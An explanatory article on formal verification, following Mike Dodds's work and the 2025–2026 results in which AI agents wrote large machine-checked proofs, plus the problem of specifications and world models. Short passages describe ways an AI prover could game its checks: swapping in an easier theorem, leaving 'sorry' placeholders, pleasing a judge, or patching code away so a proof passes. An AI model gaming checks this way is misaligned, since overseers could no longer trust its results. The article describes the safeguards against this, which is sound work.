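# Mike Dodds on formal verification, AI-written proofs and safe software

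## Dodds's work and why few programs have been proved correct

Mike Dodds is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property. He is a principal scientist at Galois, an employee-owned research company in Portland, Oregon, whose clients include the US defence research agency DARPA and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Proofs about software took a lot of work for most of Dodds's career, but since late 2024 he has argued in talks and essays that AI will make them easy to produce, and that the harder problem will then be stating what the software should do.

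According to Galois' staff page *Mike Dodds*, Dodds completed his PhD at the University of York in 2008, spent four years as a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge, returned to York as a lecturer in 2012 and joined Galois in 2017. As an academic, he researched separation logic (explained below), concurrency and hardware memory models, which describe what one processor core can see of another core's writes and in what order. According to his publication list, in 2010 he and his co-authors verified the memory manager of Version 7 Unix and found a twenty-year-old bug in the process. At Galois he has led projects including the verification of cryptographic code for AWS.

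### Proving a program correct

A tester who runs a sorting function on [3, 1, 2] and gets [1, 2, 3] has checked only that list. A proof covers every list, but someone must first write a specification, which states what "sorts" means. A natural first attempt is to require the output to be in order, with no number smaller than the one before it. But a function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is in order. The specification must therefore also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

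The second clause is also easy to get wrong. Gernot Heiser, one of the creators of the verified operating system kernel seL4, works through the same example in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog microkerneldude. If the clause requires only that the output is as long as the input and that every number in it occurs in the input, a function that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] satisfies it. The clause must require each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Heiser declines to write this last condition even semi-formally because he is sure he would get it wrong.

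The proof uses induction. Suppose the function sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and puts the number back in front of the first one that is not smaller, or at the end if all are smaller. The function returns an empty list unchanged, which satisfies both clauses. For a longer list, assume the function sorts the shorter remainder correctly. Putting the first number back in its place keeps the order and adds exactly that number, so both clauses hold for the longer list. They therefore hold for lists of any length.

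*Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024), the slides of a talk in Berkeley, breaks verification into parts that are all present in the sorting example. One is the specification. Another is the world model, a formal description of everything the proof takes as given. For the sorting function, this covers what a list is, how comparison behaves and what the programming language does with the code; for a drone, it might include the physics of flight. The third part is the proof, which people write as code in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The fourth is the proof checker, the small trusted part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects the finished proof. The checker catches a bad step no matter who wrote it, but it does not catch a bad specification, so it would accept a valid proof that the empty-list function meets the one-clause specification.

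### Separation logic and threads

Most real programs use many pointers, which are variables that hold a memory address, and two pointers may hold the same address. Suppose x and y both point to a 3, and the program writes 4 through x. Then y still points to a 3 only if the two addresses differ. Earlier logics needed complicated descriptions of everything else that such a write might change.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, deals with this in its notation. The formula x ↦ 3 ∗ y ↦ 3 means that memory splits into two parts that do not overlap, with x pointing to a 3 in one part and y pointing to a 3 in the other. A specification has the form {P} C {Q}: if P holds before the command C runs, Q holds afterwards. The central rule is the frame rule, which MPI-SWS's *Basics of separation logic* calls the crux of the method:

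> From {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ F} C {Q ∗ F}, provided that C changes no variable that F mentions.

F is the frame, the memory that C does not touch. Someone who has proved that writing 4 through x turns x ↦ 3 into x ↦ 4 can therefore add y ↦ 3 to both sides without further proof. The rule saves more work when applied to whole procedures. *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019) gives the example of a procedure that deletes a tree by deleting its left half, then its right half, then the root. Its specification describes a tree before the call and empty memory after it, and mentions no other memory. At each of the two inner calls, the frame rule shows that the rest of the tree is unchanged, and the proof stays the same size however large the surrounding program is.

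Threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, make proofs even harder because another thread may change memory between any two steps. An established method, rely-guarantee reasoning, describes which changes each piece of code may make and which changes other threads may make. Both descriptions stay fixed while the code runs, but real programs start a thread with a "fork" command and later wait for it with a "join", so what the other threads can do changes partway through.

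*Deny-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dodds, Feng and colleagues, 2009) shows a limit of rely-guarantee reasoning with a small program. The main thread sets x to 0 and forks two threads, T1 and T2. T1 raises an error if x is 1, then sets x to 1. T2 sets x to 2, then raises an error if x is 3. The main thread waits for T1 to finish, sets x to 2, and waits for T2. A person can see that no error occurs and that x ends as 2, but rely-guarantee reasoning cannot prove it.

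Their remedy was to split up permissions in the way that separation logic splits up memory. For each possible change to a shared variable, a thread is in one of four positions:

| | Other threads may make the change | Other threads may not |
|---|---|---|
| **This thread may** | guarantee permission | full permission |
| **This thread may not** | no permission | deny permission |

Guarantee and deny permissions can be split, so a thread can give away half of one and keep the other half, and two matching halves make a full permission again. In the example, the main thread starts with full permission over everything. It gives the first thread full permission to set x to 1. No other thread can then do that, so the first thread cannot find x equal to 1 before setting it. The second thread gets half a guarantee permission for writing 2 and half a deny permission for writing 3, and the main thread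 keeps the other halves. When the main thread joins the first thread, it gets that thread's permission back. From then on, other threads can change x only by setting it to 2, so x stays 2 once the main thread has set it to 2. Dodds and his co-authors formalized the logic and all its proofs in Isabelle, and in 2025 Dodds returned to the paper to see whether an AI system could formalize it in Lean.

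### What industry uses

In the 2024 talk Dodds counted three kinds of proof technology that companies really deploy, and each gives up something different.

Fully automated program analysis looks for one category of bug across an entire codebase. Facebook's Infer, which grew out of separation logic, looks for memory errors, while AWS's Tiros and Zelkova look for misconfigured cloud systems. Such tools can analyze millions of lines of code, and engineers can run them without special training, but they raise false alarms, miss real bugs and handle only very limited properties. Dodds (2022) points out in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* that Infer can establish memory safety (the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not) only where the code uses memory in fairly simple ways.

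Model checking turns a whole system into a logical formula, which an automatic solver then checks. It is exhaustive and needs little human help, so it suits the arithmetic unit of a processor or a single cipher. However, it soon stops working as the system grows.

The remaining approach is the expert-written proof, which Dodds calls "white glove" verification. Experts proved seL4 correct this way, and Dodds puts AWS LibCrypto, AWS's cryptographic library, in the same group. Experts can prove very deep properties with this approach, but each line of code takes a great deal of labour, and later changes to the code take just as much.

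Dodds guesses, with low confidence, that fewer than 1,000 engineers in US industry concentrate on proof. Ter Beek (2024) surveys formal methods in industry and finds a broad range of successes in railways and well beyond. Both can be true, since many industries may use formal methods but apply them to very little of their software.

### What the proofs cost

The AWS LibCrypto project shows why proofs can take so much labour. In *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, Boston, Breese, Dodds and colleagues (2021) verified code for AES-256-GCM, which encrypts data, and SHA-384, which computes a short fingerprint of it. They proved that the code is memory safe and that, for a chosen set of input sizes, it gives the output the specification prescribes. Their tool, Galois's Software Analysis Workbench, works out each output of the program as a mathematical function of its inputs and compares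 that function with the specification. An automatic solver can often do the comparison alone, but it could not do so here because programmers had spent years making the code fast and had not written it with proof in mind.

One step of SHA-384 shows how optimized code can differ from its specification. The specification takes a number x, rotates its bits by 28, 34 and 39 places, and combines the three results with XOR. The production code rotates x by 5, XORs the result with x, rotates that by 6, XORs it with x again, and rotates the result by 28. The rotations accumulate (5 + 6 + 28 = 39, and 6 + 28 = 34), so the answer is the same. But someone has to prove that, and heavily optimized code contains dozens or hundreds of such tricks stacked on each other.

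Dodds reports that the two algorithms took experienced proof engineers about nine person-months. A few difficult steps took most of the effort, and it was hard to tell beforehand which ones they would be, which makes such work hard to price. Dodds's essay *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* (2025), published by Galois, gives an example from the same library. The team proved its core theorems for a set of fixed key sizes and then for keys of any size. The two versions look almost identical, but the second took nearly as much work as the first.

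Heiser corrects the usual figures for seL4, 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. People wrote 165,000 of those lines by hand, for 8,500 lines of code, a ratio of about 19 to 1. The proof of the kernel itself took 11 person-years, and most of the remaining time went into libraries and tools that later projects could reuse. Those 11 person-years are still about five times the 2.2 that the team spent designing and writing the kernel. One later change, to under 5 percent of the code, took about another person-year of proof work.

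Heiser also warns against applying the 19 to 1 ratio to other programs. Proving that a sorting function returns the right items takes much more work than proving that its output is in order, although the code is the same. Earlier research by Matichuk and colleagues found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. If so, seL4 took so much work mainly because its specification is large, at 4,900 lines, and because nearly everything in the kernel depends on everything else. The original team expected that a second, similar kernel would need only six person-years of proof. Heiser, writing in April 2025, did not expect anyone to verify a system really like seL4 with much less work any time soon.

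### Why most projects never start

Dodds went to Galois to do research but found himself on sales calls. Most of them ended without a project, even though the potential clients were interested enough to talk. The essay explains that clients weigh costs against benefits, and for most potential projects the costs are too high. Successes such as seL4 don't contradict this, because research funding paid for them. They show that a verified kernel is possible, but not that a company should buy one.

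Few programs have been proved correct partly because clients see little benefit until a proof is finished. In a typical theorem-proving project, the team writes definitions, then proves lemmas, and finally proves the main theorem. When a client asked what a modest budget would buy, the answer might be some definitions. Dodds would then suggest four times the time and eight times the money, and the client usually did not call back. Tests are useful from the start, since the first few find some bugs and writing more finds more.

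The essay's most provocative claim is that "no one cares about correctness". Dodds means that many developers have already accounted for the bugs that remain, so they would gain almost nothing from having fewer, even if they aren't happy with broken software. This is true even of some companies that make things that fly or drive. A Galois colleague talked to a leader at one maker of high-assurance systems, who saw no value in better reliability or security because neither affected the company's sales. Compliance testing was a problem for the company because its engineers had to write millions of tests by hand before it could sell the product.

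Even a client who does care can usually do something cheaper first. Many teams have few tests or don't routinely review code, and more tests would be a better use of their money. One option is to sell proofs only for code that has already been through all the other checks. AWS LibCrypto met that standard because its code came from the widely used library OpenSSL after years of audits, but very few components are that critical and very few owners are that careful. Proofs also can't simply replace the cheaper methods, because code review has uses besides finding bugs and certifiers often require particular kinds of test. Dodds would rather combine proofs with those methods, as Galois is trying to do with CN, a tool that both tests and verifies C code.

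All this is based on one company's sales experience, and AWS's record complicates it. Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, reports in *An unexpected discovery* that a formal specification let engineers update part of AWS's storage service every one to two months, up from three or four times a year. A proved-correct version of the engine that decides who may access what runs 50 percent faster than the old one, because engineers could optimize aggressively and rerun the proofs after each change. AWS certainly cares about correctness, but much of what Cook advertises is speed, the kind of benefit Dodds says clients will pay for.

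According to the abstract of a keynote at the seL4 Summit (2026), the remaining obstacles to uptake are largely self-inflicted: over-promising, painful tools and a habit of staying in the lab. Dodds rejects the idea that engineers are merely unaware or put off by bad interfaces. But the two views differ less than they seem to, because he counts the effort of learning and using a tool as part of its cost.

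A proof project becomes viable when it gets cheaper or when it solves a problem the client already has. The essay leans towards the second as the easier route. By April 2026, Dodds was stressing lower costs. In the abstract of his lecture *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* (2026), he wrote that the obstacle to verification had always been the difficulty of the mathematical reasoning, and that AI might be about to change that.

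## AI as an untrusted writer of proofs

Nearly all of that difficulty lies in finding proofs. Checking a finished proof is easy, because the proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps by a fixed set of rules, and it gives the same result every time. The person searching for a proof has no such rules to follow. They must repeatedly choose which lemma to prove or what to do induction on, and a bad choice may go unnoticed for weeks. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), an article for Galois, Dodds recalls joking that the field's main strategy was "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students".

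The checker tests a proof the same way no matter who found it, so an AI can take the students' place without anyone having to trust it. Even an AI that fails ninety-nine times in a hundred may be useful, since the checker rejects the failures and they use up only computing time. But the AI must not be able to edit the theorem, or it could swap in an easier one. Lean also lets an author write "sorry" where a proof should go and accepts the file with a warning, so someone has to make sure that no "sorry" remains. A person can then read only the theorem's statement and ignore the proof, however long it is.

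Developers can also use the checker's verdict to train the AI. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. For most kinds of writing, somebody has to judge the attempts, and the system may learn to produce answers that merely look good to the judge. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learned to find proofs by working in Lean, where a proof either passes or fails. This rewards the system for proving the theorems it is given, but not for choosing theorems worth proving.

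### The forecast of January 2025

Dodds applied the idea to AI-written code in *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics* (2025), also published by Galois. OpenAI had just announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 25 percent on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored 2 percent. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that its makers keep private so that no model can memorize the answers.

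The article argues that formal methods depend on mathematically capable people, who are scarce and expensive. If AI could do their work, a tool might verify software as the programmer types it, or audit existing software at scale and fix the bugs. Formal methods could also help with AI's tendency to make up false answers. A company may not want to use code from an AI that does this, however capable, but if a trusted tool can establish that the code meets its specification, the company can rely on the tool instead.

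Dodds was cautious about o3's results. Some of its answers had cost more than $1,000 each. OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to it while developing o3, although Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, withheld some problems. Dodds also acknowledged that superhuman mathematics might change little outside mathematics, just as superhuman chess had changed little outside chess. Galois planned to watch whether scores rose and costs fell.

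Models' scores on FrontierMath had risen to 94 percent by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Binder judges in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that frontier systems are now superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, and reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with internal Claude models. FrontierMath is only indirect evidence about verification, because its answers are numbers and other simple objects, chosen to be easy to grade, and a model can get one right without writing a proof.

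### The Lean experiment

Dodds taught himself Lean in 2025 and found it frustrating, so he looked for shortcuts. He installed AI models from a couple of recent papers that specialize in proving Lean theorems, and none of them really helped. He decided that they did only one of the five jobs involved in formalizing a theory:

1. working out which concepts and theorems the theory needs
2. expressing them in Lean's syntax, types and libraries
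3. breaking big theorems into smaller lemmas
4. proving the individual theorems
5. finding out why Lean has rejected something

Someone doing one of these jobs often has to stop and do another. Dodds once set out to prove that a function was associative and discovered that it wasn't, because of the data type he had chosen. He had to replace the type with finite maps (lookup tables with finitely many entries) and then rewrite several definitions and proofs. This is more like software engineering than solving a mathematics problem, so he tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that breaks a request into steps, edits files, runs tools and reacts to their output. Anthropic had not designed or marketed Claude Code for proving theorems.

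The test was to formalize the 2009 paper on deny-guarantee reasoning. Dodds had forgotten most of its details, and he started with an empty repository. Claude Code converted the paper and its technical report to plain text and wrote a plan for the whole formalization. Dodds then acted as what he calls a project manager. He told the agent to start on the next stage, looked at what it produced and redirected it when it went wrong. He had it state each theorem first, with "sorry" in place of a proof, and fill in the proof later. He avoided writing any Lean himself, apart from a few fixes, mostly for parsing errors.

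Dodds got about halfway through the plan, producing 2,535 lines of Lean, about 1,232 of them proof. For a typical theorem, the agent wrote a first attempt, ran Lean's build command, read the error messages, tried a correction and built again. After several rounds, the proof was often correct. Dodds suspects that Lean's strictness, which makes it arduous for people, helps an agent because each rejection comes with detailed feedback. Partway through, he installed an add-on that let the agent inspect unfinished proofs and run snippets of test code, and the agent became noticeably better at proving theorems.

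Individual requests went very differently:

| Outcome | How often | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle | Rare | The agent got a large, complex task right in one go |
| Slow progress | The median case | The first attempt went in the right direction but needed more rounds with Dodds |
| Thrashing | Fairly common | The agent kept trying similar fixes for the same error, often after changing a core type |
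| Shallow persistent mistake | Fairly rare | The agent repeatedly failed to fix something simple, often a parsing error |
| Deep persistent mistake | Rare | The agent made a conceptual error that Dodds did not notice and that caused no build error |

Dodds thought the work had probably taken longer than doing it by hand because of the deep mistakes. The agent tended to write its misunderstanding into code comments, then rely on those comments in later rounds. By the time Dodds noticed, the error had spread through many changes, and he needed his own experience with proof assistants to untangle it. Each request also took 5 to 10 minutes, too short a wait to do much else. He never formalized the paper by hand for comparison, so this is his estimate. But he points to a study by the evaluation group METR in which developers thought AI had made them more productive when it had slowed them down.

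He also had less confidence in the result than he would have had in an expert's. Lean had checked the theorems, but it cannot catch a bad definition, such as one that counts every list as sorted, just as it cannot catch a bad specification. Dodds says definitions made up more than 60 percent of the code, although by his own line counts everything besides proof was only about half. Either way, somebody would have to audit more than a thousand lines. The definitions looked plausible, and it was mildly reassuring that they were consistent enough to prove things about. Ideally an auditor would need to read only a small core of obviously correct definitions, but Dodds doubts that most formalizations can have one.

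### ACL2 and Galois's other trials

In October 2025 Dodds tried AI-written proofs in ACL2, a proof assistant he had never used, and got through more than 50 textbook theorems in three to four hours. Knowing the tool evidently mattered much less than it once had. But a textbook author has already chosen the definitions and divided the material into manageable pieces, so the test mostly skipped those tasks, which had gone badly wrong in Lean.

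Galois had started with a much narrower trial, published in November 2024, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the arguments of C functions could be null. A null pointer holds no usable address, and a program that follows one usually crashes, so anyone verifying memory safety needs to know which pointers can be null. GPT-4o's answers are only judgements, so someone still has to prove or test them before relying on them.

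The company has since taken on larger projects. Galois' *AI + formal methods* lists work on verifying old VPN software, generating memory-safe parsers (the code that reads structured input) and rewriting C programs step by step in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. It describes work under way and reports no results, so readers can't yet judge from it how well any of this works.

### Formalizing whole papers in 2026

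Dodds expected that if AI kept improving at long tasks, it might soon prove theorems as well as human experts. Dmitriy Traytel, who builds tools that connect AI agents to Isabelle, ran an experiment closely comparable to Dodds's in Lean. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how he asked Claude to formalize the main result of a recent paper in financial mathematics. His prompt was more or less "formalize this", followed by encouragement to keep going and an occasional suggestion to look in Isabelle's library. The finished proof took three weeks and over 100,000 lines.

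Dodds had supervised every stage of his project, whereas Traytel picked a subject he knew little about so that he would not be tempted to check on the agent every hour. The audit problem remained, because the main theorem has a complicated statement and Traytel says he is in no position to discuss the mathematics. Someone who knows the field has to confirm that the Isabelle statement matches the paper's.

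The agents' tendency to lose track of long projects also turned out to be partly fixable. Claude produced the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, but Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University and their collaborators. It keeps a graph of how theorem statements depend on one another, which agents use to decide what to prove next. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab where some of the builders work, the proof took 11 days and required 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. A human project manager could not have kept the agents on track by reading every theorem.

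### Proofs about real software

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. This was the most direct test of whether software can be verified with much less effort. Anthropic claims that formal verification no longer needs the years of expert work that made it impractical for most projects.

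The two companies reused tests instead of writing specifications. Many open-source projects use OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. Each project supplies a fuzz harness, a short program that passes the random bytes to the library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the pipeline turns a harness into a theorem. The pipeline compiles the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design, with extra checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. It then combines the program with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and automatically generates a statement that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude then has to prove that statement in Rocq.

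If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new statement about the patched program. This gives Claude some control over what it has to prove. It could, for example, remove so much of the program that nothing is left to crash. The pipeline therefore penalizes patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and the team logs and audits every patch.

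Claude proved such statements for 239 harnesses. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, and the total is 180 million (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The handwritten proof for seL4, by comparison, has 165,000 lines. Rocq checks the proofs that Claude finds, and Lim and colleagues note that the proofs need essentially no manual review. People still have to trust the harness and the exact theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and the Rocq checker with the computer it runs on.

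The work also found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in the widely used XML library libexpat. It also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

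Most of the theorems are much shallower than that. A harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, and the proof covers only that sequence. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that reads data from a stream. Its harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof can show that this sequence never crashes. But the library checks each request against the length of the whole stream and ignores how much the caller has already read. A program that asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream therefore reads 16 bytes past the end. Across 29 of the libraries, Lim and colleagues found that the harnesses mention on average only 22.1 percent of the functions a library offers to other programs.

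The proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs on RISC-V, while much deployed software runs on x86 processors. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

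Google DeepMind set out to verify a deeper property of a single product, the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that agents in a system called AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the app's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 6.5 million lines, and notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging and leaves out much of Signal's library. Even so, proving that compiled code keeps its cryptographic guarantees is much closer to the work Dodds and his colleagues did for AWS than proving that a program never crashes.

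It is harder to say how much cheaper this has become. The work clearly takes less expert labour, but computing is now part of the cost, and Lim and colleagues list the token cost of generating proofs (roughly, the charge for the text the AI reads and writes) among the things that still need to come down. Engineers at the company category.xyz spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a Rocq proof about transaction fees. They would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95 percent of that work, but they have not rerun the project to find out. None of these results is a proof of everything a kernel should do, as seL4's is, so Heiser's doubts about making such proofs much cheaper still stand.

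### The bitter lesson

Dodds's Lean experiment led him to expect that formal methods would go through the "bitter lesson". The phrase comes from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods backed by more computing power keep overtaking methods that researchers build from their own expertise. This had already happened in image recognition and translation. Dodds predicted that AI tools with no particular expertise in proof would make much of the clever, careful work in formal methods obsolete, and noted that many of his colleagues were resisting the idea. He thought the field's ideas would still be essential in the longer run, because an AI needs many of the same tools as a person to break up, analyse and debug a proof.

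The results of 2026 fit both halves of the forecast fairly well. Claude, a general-purpose model, wrote the proofs about the 123 libraries, Fermat's Last Theorem and Traytel's financial mathematics, but it had help from specialists each time. Traytel's agent used a component that shows it the live state of an Isabelle proof, much as Dodds's add-on had done for Lean. The Fermat project stalled until the agents had a theorem graph, and the library proofs relied on Theorem's models of RISC-V and Linux. Leip writes that the x86 project aimed from the start to combine frontier models with expert human guidance.

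## What a proof leaves open: specifications and world models

Anthropic and Theorem could state theorems about 123 libraries because the libraries came with test programs. For most software, nobody has a precise statement to prove, and Dodds expects that lack to become the main obstacle as proofs get easier to produce. He makes this argument in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), an essay for Galois.

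### GCC and the web browser

Dodds imagines two alien invasions. In the first, the aliens will spare humanity if it hands over a formally verified version of GCC within a year. GCC is a widely used compiler, which turns source code into machine code. Governments put Xavier Leroy, who led the work on the verified C compiler CompCert, in charge and fill warehouses with mathematicians. The job is enormous, but CompCert shows how to do it. Dodds bets that it would cost less than the $2.2 to $2.4 billion spent on one phase of the Marvel films.

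In the second invasion, the aliens want a verified web browser. Leroy asks for a formal definition of a web browser, and nobody can give him one. Chrome has no formal specification, so there is nothing to verify it against.

Dodds's hypothesis is that once a system has a good specification, verifying it is "not difficult, merely expensive". His claim about browsers and word processors goes much further. He thinks there is reason to believe that "no precise and coherent specification can be written" for them. A useful specification, as a rule of thumb, has five marks:

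- It is mathematically clean, so a fairly simple set of mathematical notions can express it.
- It is easy to reason about, and people can study it in place of the system.
- It is encapsulated, meaning that it describes what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else.
- Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match it.
- It stays much the same when the system changes.

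Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (very small operating system kernels, such as seL4) fit this description, and they are also the systems people have managed to verify. A published standard for a cipher, for example, fixes the output for every key and message, and every user wants exactly that output. In his 2024 talk, Dodds ranked systems from easiest to hardest to specify, starting with cryptographic algorithms and operating systems, followed by document formats, physical systems such as nuclear reactors, and web browsers. He knew of industrial examples only at the two easiest levels.

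Even the easy systems are easy only because of tools that took half a century to develop. Cerberus, a highly accurate formal model of the C language, took several person-years to build, test and discuss.

### Too many partial specifications

Most systems have some sort of specification. When Dodds asks potential clients for one, they may offer two PowerPoint slides or a 7,000-page requirements document. There may also be user manuals, tests, comments in the code and the team's unwritten knowledge. None of these covers everything, and they contradict each other. If Galois finds that the system does something the document rules out, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago.

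Writing a formal specification with the client often goes no better. Dodds asks whether the system should allow some behaviour, and the client has never thought about it, or about what else the system would then have to allow. Engineers rarely have a complete view of what a system should do, and they can build it without one.

Informal documents work well enough because people write them for other people, who can cope with gaps and mistakes. Dodds thinks most systems obey some formal specification in their core functions. Outside the core, it soon becomes unclear what the system should do, or whether its designer should care.

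### The PDF that could not be classified

PDF looks easy to specify because it has a published standard, an industry body that maintains it (the PDF Association), and a huge supply of examples. Galois spent several years formalizing it for SafeDocs, a DARPA programme to make electronic documents safer to open. The company built DaeDaLus for this work, a language for defining formats precisely enough that a tool can generate a parser from the definition.

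The difficulty begins with faulty files. Someone who can't open a PDF usually blames the PDF reader, not the program that created the file, so every reader tries to repair mistakes, each a little differently. *Blind Spots* (2023) gives an example from the PDF reader MuPDF. The standard requires the marker "endobj" at the end of each object in a file, but MuPDF sometimes accepts anything that starts with "e". Another reader may ignore the faulty marker and continue to the next correct one, so it gets different content from the same file.

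Readers can also disagree because the standard has a gap. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes one that dates from the first PDF specification in 1993. A small image embedded in a page can have its width listed under the name "Width" or the abbreviation "W". For decades the standard had no rule for an image that had both, with different values. Galois made a test file of eight images that exploited this and similar conflicts, and six prominent viewers displayed it very differently.

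In a large collection, some PDFs conform closely to the standard and others are plainly malicious. Dodds says that most files are neither, and that nobody can say whether those are good or bad. The SafeDocs evaluators assembled 100,001 good files and 100,001 bad ones, according to *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex* (2022). But PDF experts chose those files by hand so that the right answer would be known, and it may not be known for files in ordinary use.

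The formal specification that Galois ended up with didn't match what real file readers do, and it didn't capture what people would consider correct behaviour either. A proof that a reader conformed to it would therefore not have shown that users' files would open or that the reader handled every bad file properly.

The work was still useful. The 1993 gap came to light because the Galois team was writing the rule for these images in DaeDaLus and wanted to simplify it. The PDF Association then discussed the gap and decided that the abbreviation takes precedence. Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues (2024) report in *Daedalus* that their reference parser was the only one without defects when a red team attacked it and several others. A specification can evidently help people build a much better program even if not everybody accepts it.

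Dodds includes parsers in his list of easy systems, but his main example of a hard one is a PDF parser. The difficulty evidently depends less on the kind of program than on whether people agree about its inputs.

### How a theorem loses its caveats

A precise theorem may still mislead the people who rely on it. For the AWS LibCrypto proofs, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats about what the proofs meant. This was better than telling the client that the code was correct, but it took a lot of time, and the client needed technical staff who could discuss the caveats. Even then, someone had to understand the library to understand them.

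Caveats also tend to disappear as people pass the result on. Galois gives the client's engineers technical results with technical caveats. The engineers simplify both, and their chief technology officer hears only the simplified results. The publicity staff then announce that the system has no bugs. Each person has given an honest, reasonable explanation to someone less technical, but three months later the client finds a horrible bug and is angry with Galois. The bug may be in something the proof doesn't cover, the theorem may permit it, or the client may have changed something the proof assumed.

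Experts rely on shorthand too. Dodds admits he hasn't read seL4's formal model in detail, and guesses that most seL4 users haven't either.

A very small program can have the same problem. Leftpad adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length, and people have proved several versions correct. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) explains why most of them may still have bugs. The proofs establish that the output has the right length under some definition of length, but users want lines of text to align on the screen. The verified Lean version adds too few dashes before a Hebrew letter with several marks on it. A stronger theorem would have to define what looks aligned to a person, which may depend on the font.

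### When the world model is wrong

A verified system can fail even if its specification is exactly what everyone wanted, because every proof also depends on a world model. Suppose an operating system must never let data flow from a high-security program to a low-security one. In the approach Dodds sketches, the verifier tags data with security levels, models each operation of the system in logic, and proves that every operation respects the tags. The verifier chooses separately whether to include the hardware in the model.

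The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, exploit hardware that such models usually leave out. A processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched remains in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can cause a wrong guess that makes the processor fetch data from an address that depends on a secret value. The attacker then times a series of memory reads to find the address that is already in the cache, because reading it is faster, and works out the secret from that address.

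If the world model describes the values in memory but not how long a read takes, a secret can leak through timing even though the theorem remains true. Dodds used Spectre and the related attack Meltdown to make this point in his April 2026 lecture in Washington, according to *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), a machine-made digest of the talk. A verifier could add timing to the model, but would then also have to describe the processor's cache and speculative execution. As Computer Things notes, dropping an assumption makes the proof harder and restricts what it can establish.

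### The bug in Lean's runtime

The lecture also mentioned a bug that had become known the same week. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems was that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes having a Claude agent search the code for bugs, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs.

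It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because each array needs a 24-byte header. On a 64-bit machine, the largest possible n is 2⁶⁴ − 1. Adding 24 makes the total too large for the machine to represent, so it wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and may copy far more into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error if its listed compressed size were enormous.

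Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. The agent also found that this part uses the size stated in the file without checking it, so a false size can make the program run out of memory and crash.

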